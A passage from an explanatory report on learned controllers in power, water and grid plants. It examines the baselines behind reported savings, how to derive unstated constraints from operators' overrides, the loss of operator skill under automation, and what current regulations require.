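If steam pressure is 0.70 and air flow is 0.58, the difference is 0.12. A tolerance, τ, of 0.15 allows this difference, but 0.10 forbids it. Someone who knows the unit is supposed to choose τ. Ashraf and colleagues tried six values and found that tolerances up to 0.15 kept the suggestions similar to normal operation.

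The paper presents this as a way to build in experts' knowledge, but it doesn't describe eliciting any. The relationships came from the data, so the constraint preserves how the unit was run, whether or not that was sensible. The constraint also can't represent a limit that depends on an exception or on the order of events. The researchers tested the calculated settings by keeping the unit close to them and averaging the results over ten minutes, which doesn't show what a learned controller would do if it ran the unit continuously.

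They report an average gain of 0.64 percentage points in efficiency and a heat rate 93 kJ/kWh lower. However, they appear to have compared the results with the model's predictions for those settings rather than with how the unit had run before. In one test the measured efficiency was 42.43 per cent and the predicted value 40.82; in another they were 41.55 and 41.61. If so, the gain may show only that the model tends to underestimate the unit's performance. On data it hadn't been trained on, the model's typical errors were 0.38 percentage points and 69.5 kJ/kWh, not much smaller than the gains. The best efficiency in the tests was barely above the 42.35 per cent already in the records.

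### Water and grids

*The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that RLCore's software controls water treatment in Drayton Valley, a town of about 8,000 people in Alberta. The software adjusts chemical doses and how often the plant washes its filters, keeping each change within a range the operators set. But a fixed range can't express a rule such as waiting ten minutes after a wash, or an exception for fires.

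Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), who include RLCore's chief executive, Martha White, give a more cautious account of work at the same plant in the technical paper *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*. They used a pilot filtration unit, where their program predicted sensor readings but took no actions, so the paper provides no evidence about control. It doesn't contradict Hemmadi's report, since the two may concern different equipment or different stages of the work.

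Their results do matter for constraints that need a forecast. Predictions from two neural networks tended to break down after 50 to 100 steps of a 30,000-step run. Models that reused stretches of recorded data did better, although they were accurate for some sensors and less so for others. A controller that predicts the next reading well may therefore not be able to foresee a violation several hours away.

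An earlier pilot took a more formal approach, using a system based on a constrained decision process for a year at a wastewater plant in Lleida, Spain. The plant's electricity use fell by 13.5 per cent, according to *IBM Cognitive Technology Helps Aqualia to Reduce Costs and Save Resources*. Such results are still unusual. *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems*, a review of research on water filtration, considers automated decision-making less mature than prediction, especially in full-scale plants, and lists operators' lack of trust among the persistent barriers. *Wastewater Membrane Bioreactors* warns against crediting machine learning with savings that full-scale plants achieved under conventional control.

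Electricity grids are further behind. *RL2Grid* (2025) is a set of test problems designed with grid operators, including France's RTE and Germany's 50Hertz. Its safety constraints and rules of thumb draw on the operators' expertise, which makes it more realistic than a benchmark with invented limits. But it runs in simulation, and *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the gap between such tests and real grids as a significant challenge. Researchers have put operators' expertise into simulated grids, while the companies with controllers in real plants have published little about how they obtained their limits.

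### What the savings were measured against

The reported savings are hard to compare because each project used a different baseline:

| Installation | What acts on the plant | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Program | About 30% less energy for the same cooling | Performance before AI control |
| University chiller plant | Program | 9% less energy | Old rules, on alternate days |
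| Mixed-use building | Program | 13% less energy | Old rules, on alternate days |
| Butadiene column | Program | About 40% less steam | Manual control |
| 660 MW coal unit | Calculated settings, in short tests | 0.64 points more efficient | Apparently the model's predictions |
| Drayton Valley water | Program, within operators' ranges | 13% less chemical use, 15% less water wasted in washing | Not stated |

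The commercial buildings provide the strongest evidence. Luo and colleagues alternated between the program and the old rules each day, ignored the first two hours after each change, and compared hours with similar weather and demand. Trane had also improved the old rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat. The team reports that the program broke its constraints about as often as the old rules did, so its energy savings don't seem to come from breaking them more often.

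The much larger savings reported at Google and ENEOS may be real, but the figures come from the companies involved. Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The Drayton Valley figures come from supporters of the project, and Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* presents them as gains that the pilot showed to be possible. Amii, whose fellows founded RLCore, claims that the company's technology improves efficiency by 10 to 20 per cent a year. Luo and colleagues also described their own system, though they published its difficulties in unusual detail.

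Sources also disagree about what counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the two commercial buildings but not Google's data centres, unless a public primary source shows that Google's system wasn't simply predictive control. Luo and colleagues say that their core algorithm is similar to the one in the data centres. The distinction matters little for constraints, because either kind of controller will exploit a missing limit.

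Failures are much harder to find. Vendors announce successes to win customers, but a utility that abandons a trial gains nothing by describing it and may have signed a confidentiality agreement. A project that ends before the program takes control also has no savings to report. But failures do happen, and according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026), panellists at an industry conference said that North American companies were cautious about AI partly because earlier digital experiments had disappointed them. The published cases are therefore good evidence that learned controllers can run real equipment within limits, but they don't show how often such projects succeed.

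### Learning from overrides

When an operator takes control from a program, the program may have been about to break a constraint that nobody had stated. An override therefore gives an engineer a specific mistake to ask about, as experts' corrections of R1's output did for McDermott.

Many control rooms already keep part of the necessary record. Tan, Schmidt and colleagues tested the Augmented Operator, an advisory tool from the engineering company ABB, on data from the Norwegian oil platform Draugen. The tool searches the log of operators' actions, including overrides and setpoint changes, for sequences that recur after an alarm or during a start-up. It also calculates how long operators waited between actions. The results can show a new operator what colleagues usually did, but not why they did it.

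A useful override log should include the operator's command, the action the program had chosen, the readings and forecasts it was using, the constraints in force, and what happened over the following hours. It should also distinguish between an operator taking over and the system handing back control because it had no permitted action. The engineer should ask why the operator intervened during the same shift if possible, but not while the operator is still dealing with the problem.

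Suppose the controller at the water works raises the flow one winter night to fill the reservoir on cheap electricity, and the operator lowers it again. What the engineer should do depends on her explanation:

| Her explanation | What to change |
|---|---|
| "The water would have gone cloudy." | Draft a new constraint |
| "That level meter sticks when it freezes." | Repair or cross-check the meter |
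| "They'd told us a main was being repaired." | Add an input for planned repairs |
| "It isn't worth the complaints to save £5." | Change the reward or the ranking of goals |
| "I'd never seen it do that before." | Nothing yet, but watch for similar cases |

If an engineer turned all five explanations into limits on flow, four of the limits would be wrong. The phone calls in Yokkaichi suggest the last explanation.

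In this case she says the water would have gone cloudy. The engineer asks whether she would have objected in summer, and she says no. In cold water, the coagulant takes longer to clump the dirt together, so at a high flow some of the dirt reaches the filters before it has clumped. They draft a rule that the flow must stay at or below 650 litres a second when the river is colder than 4 °C.

Engineers can test this rule against the plant's records because operators don't override the controller every time. Suppose the controller exceeded 650 litres a second on 40 cold nights, and operators overrode it on 11 of them. The water was cloudy by morning on 12 of the other 29 nights (41 per cent), but on only three of 50 warmer nights with the same flow (6 per cent). That difference supports the rule. If the water had been cloudy on only two of the 29 cold nights, the operators might have been overcautious.

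The comparison is imperfect because operators may have stepped in on the worst nights. A night without an override doesn't necessarily mean the operator approved, either. The operator may have been busy elsewhere, assumed the program's choice was better, or been told to leave it alone.

A successful override also prevents anyone from seeing what the program's action would have done. A simulator can help if it represents the cold-water effect. Otherwise, the engineer could make the rule a soft constraint at first and arrange a supervised trial at a slightly higher flow. The final entry should record the override that prompted it, the operator's reason, the test result and a review date.

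### When nobody runs the plant by hand

Overrides are useful only while operators know enough to make them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, who had analysed the furnace operators' talk, explained why that knowledge may not last. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, and people are bad at watching for rare events. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual.

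Bainbridge also argued that automated plants relied on people who had first learned to run them by hand, and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have the same skills. She noted that operators of manually controlled processes often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has no such preparation. Her argument rested mainly on psychological research and control-room experience, and she did not measure how fast operators lose particular skills.

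The effect probably depends on what replaces the program. In the commercial buildings, control returned to handwritten rules that could run without a skilled person. At Yokkaichi, staff can return to the conventional control system, but before the AI arrived, they had to adjust two valves by hand every 15 minutes. If operators leave at the American rate of about 8 per cent a year, about half of those who did this work will have gone within eight or nine years.

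Constraints would then become harder to renew. Suppose overrides at the water works fall from twenty a month to two. The engineers may have found most of the missing constraints, or the operators may no longer recognise the program's mistakes. To tell the difference, engineers could show newer operators recordings in which their predecessors overrode the program, stop each recording just before the override, and ask what they would do. If the newer operators see nothing wrong, overrides may have fallen because expertise has been lost.

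Bainbridge suggested giving operators regular periods of manual control, or practice on a simulator if that isn't possible. Manual control could also help keep the constraints up to date. An operator who runs filter 4 by hand for a day each month may notice that the water now turns cloudy at 75 per cent. Simulators are less useful for this because they contain only the faults and ageing programmed into them.

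Operators can also learn from automation. A member of the Yokkaichi staff said that people could gain new know-how by watching the program, and Google's operators learned new habits from their system's recommendations. But people who watch a controller that stays within its limits will see very little of what happens beyond them. A utility should therefore collect as much operator knowledge as it can in the first years of automation, while experienced operators can still compare the program with their own way of running the plant.

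### What the rules require

Current rules give utilities several reasons to document a learned controller, but rarely any reason to ask operators what they know. The voluntary guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC on AI in operational technology recommends that companies keep people responsible for decisions and plan for the AI's failure. A good list of constraints makes both easier, but a company could follow the guidance without interviewing anyone.

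The EU's AI Act, which is binding, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble describes such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. A controller that only saves electricity may therefore fall outside this category. A controller in a chemical plant may also fall outside it because chemical plants aren't on the list, although other parts of the Act could apply.

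Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and enable automatic logging. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it. The Act could ensure that operators can override a system and that the override is recorded, but it doesn't require anyone to ask them why. As adopted in 2024, it applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the date that applies to a utility depends on the amended text.

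Functional safety standards cover equipment that has to act correctly to prevent an accident. The main ones for process plants, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, require engineers to identify hazards and specify in writing what each safety function must do. They mostly concern the separate protection systems, which is one reason companies keep learned controllers out of them. IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults above the lowest of its four safety levels. A newer technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), discusses ways to use AI in safety functions but doesn't set requirements.

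Grid and nuclear regulators have paid more attention to operators' work. NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids, requires transmission operators to list the real-time tasks specific to their company and train staff to do them. American nuclear plants must base their training on a systematic analysis of each job. These rules put some of what operators know on record, but a complete list of tasks can still omit the limits and exceptions that experienced people apply. In 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which offers principles for developers and creates no new duties.

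None of these rules requires a company to record what its operators know but have never written down. The closest requirement is in an older American rule that isn't about AI. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety standard applies to plants with large quantities of certain dangerous chemicals. Their written procedures must include operating limits, the consequences of exceeding them, and how to correct or avoid such deviations. Employers must consult employees about hazard analyses, and each analysis team must include someone with experience of the process being analyzed.

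An engineer could use those procedures as a first draft of a constraint list, since they already pair each limit with a reason. But the rule doesn't require anyone to look for limits that operators follow without mentioning, and it covers only dangerous chemicals. Even at a water works with enough chlorine for the rule to apply, it would not cover the limit on filter 4.
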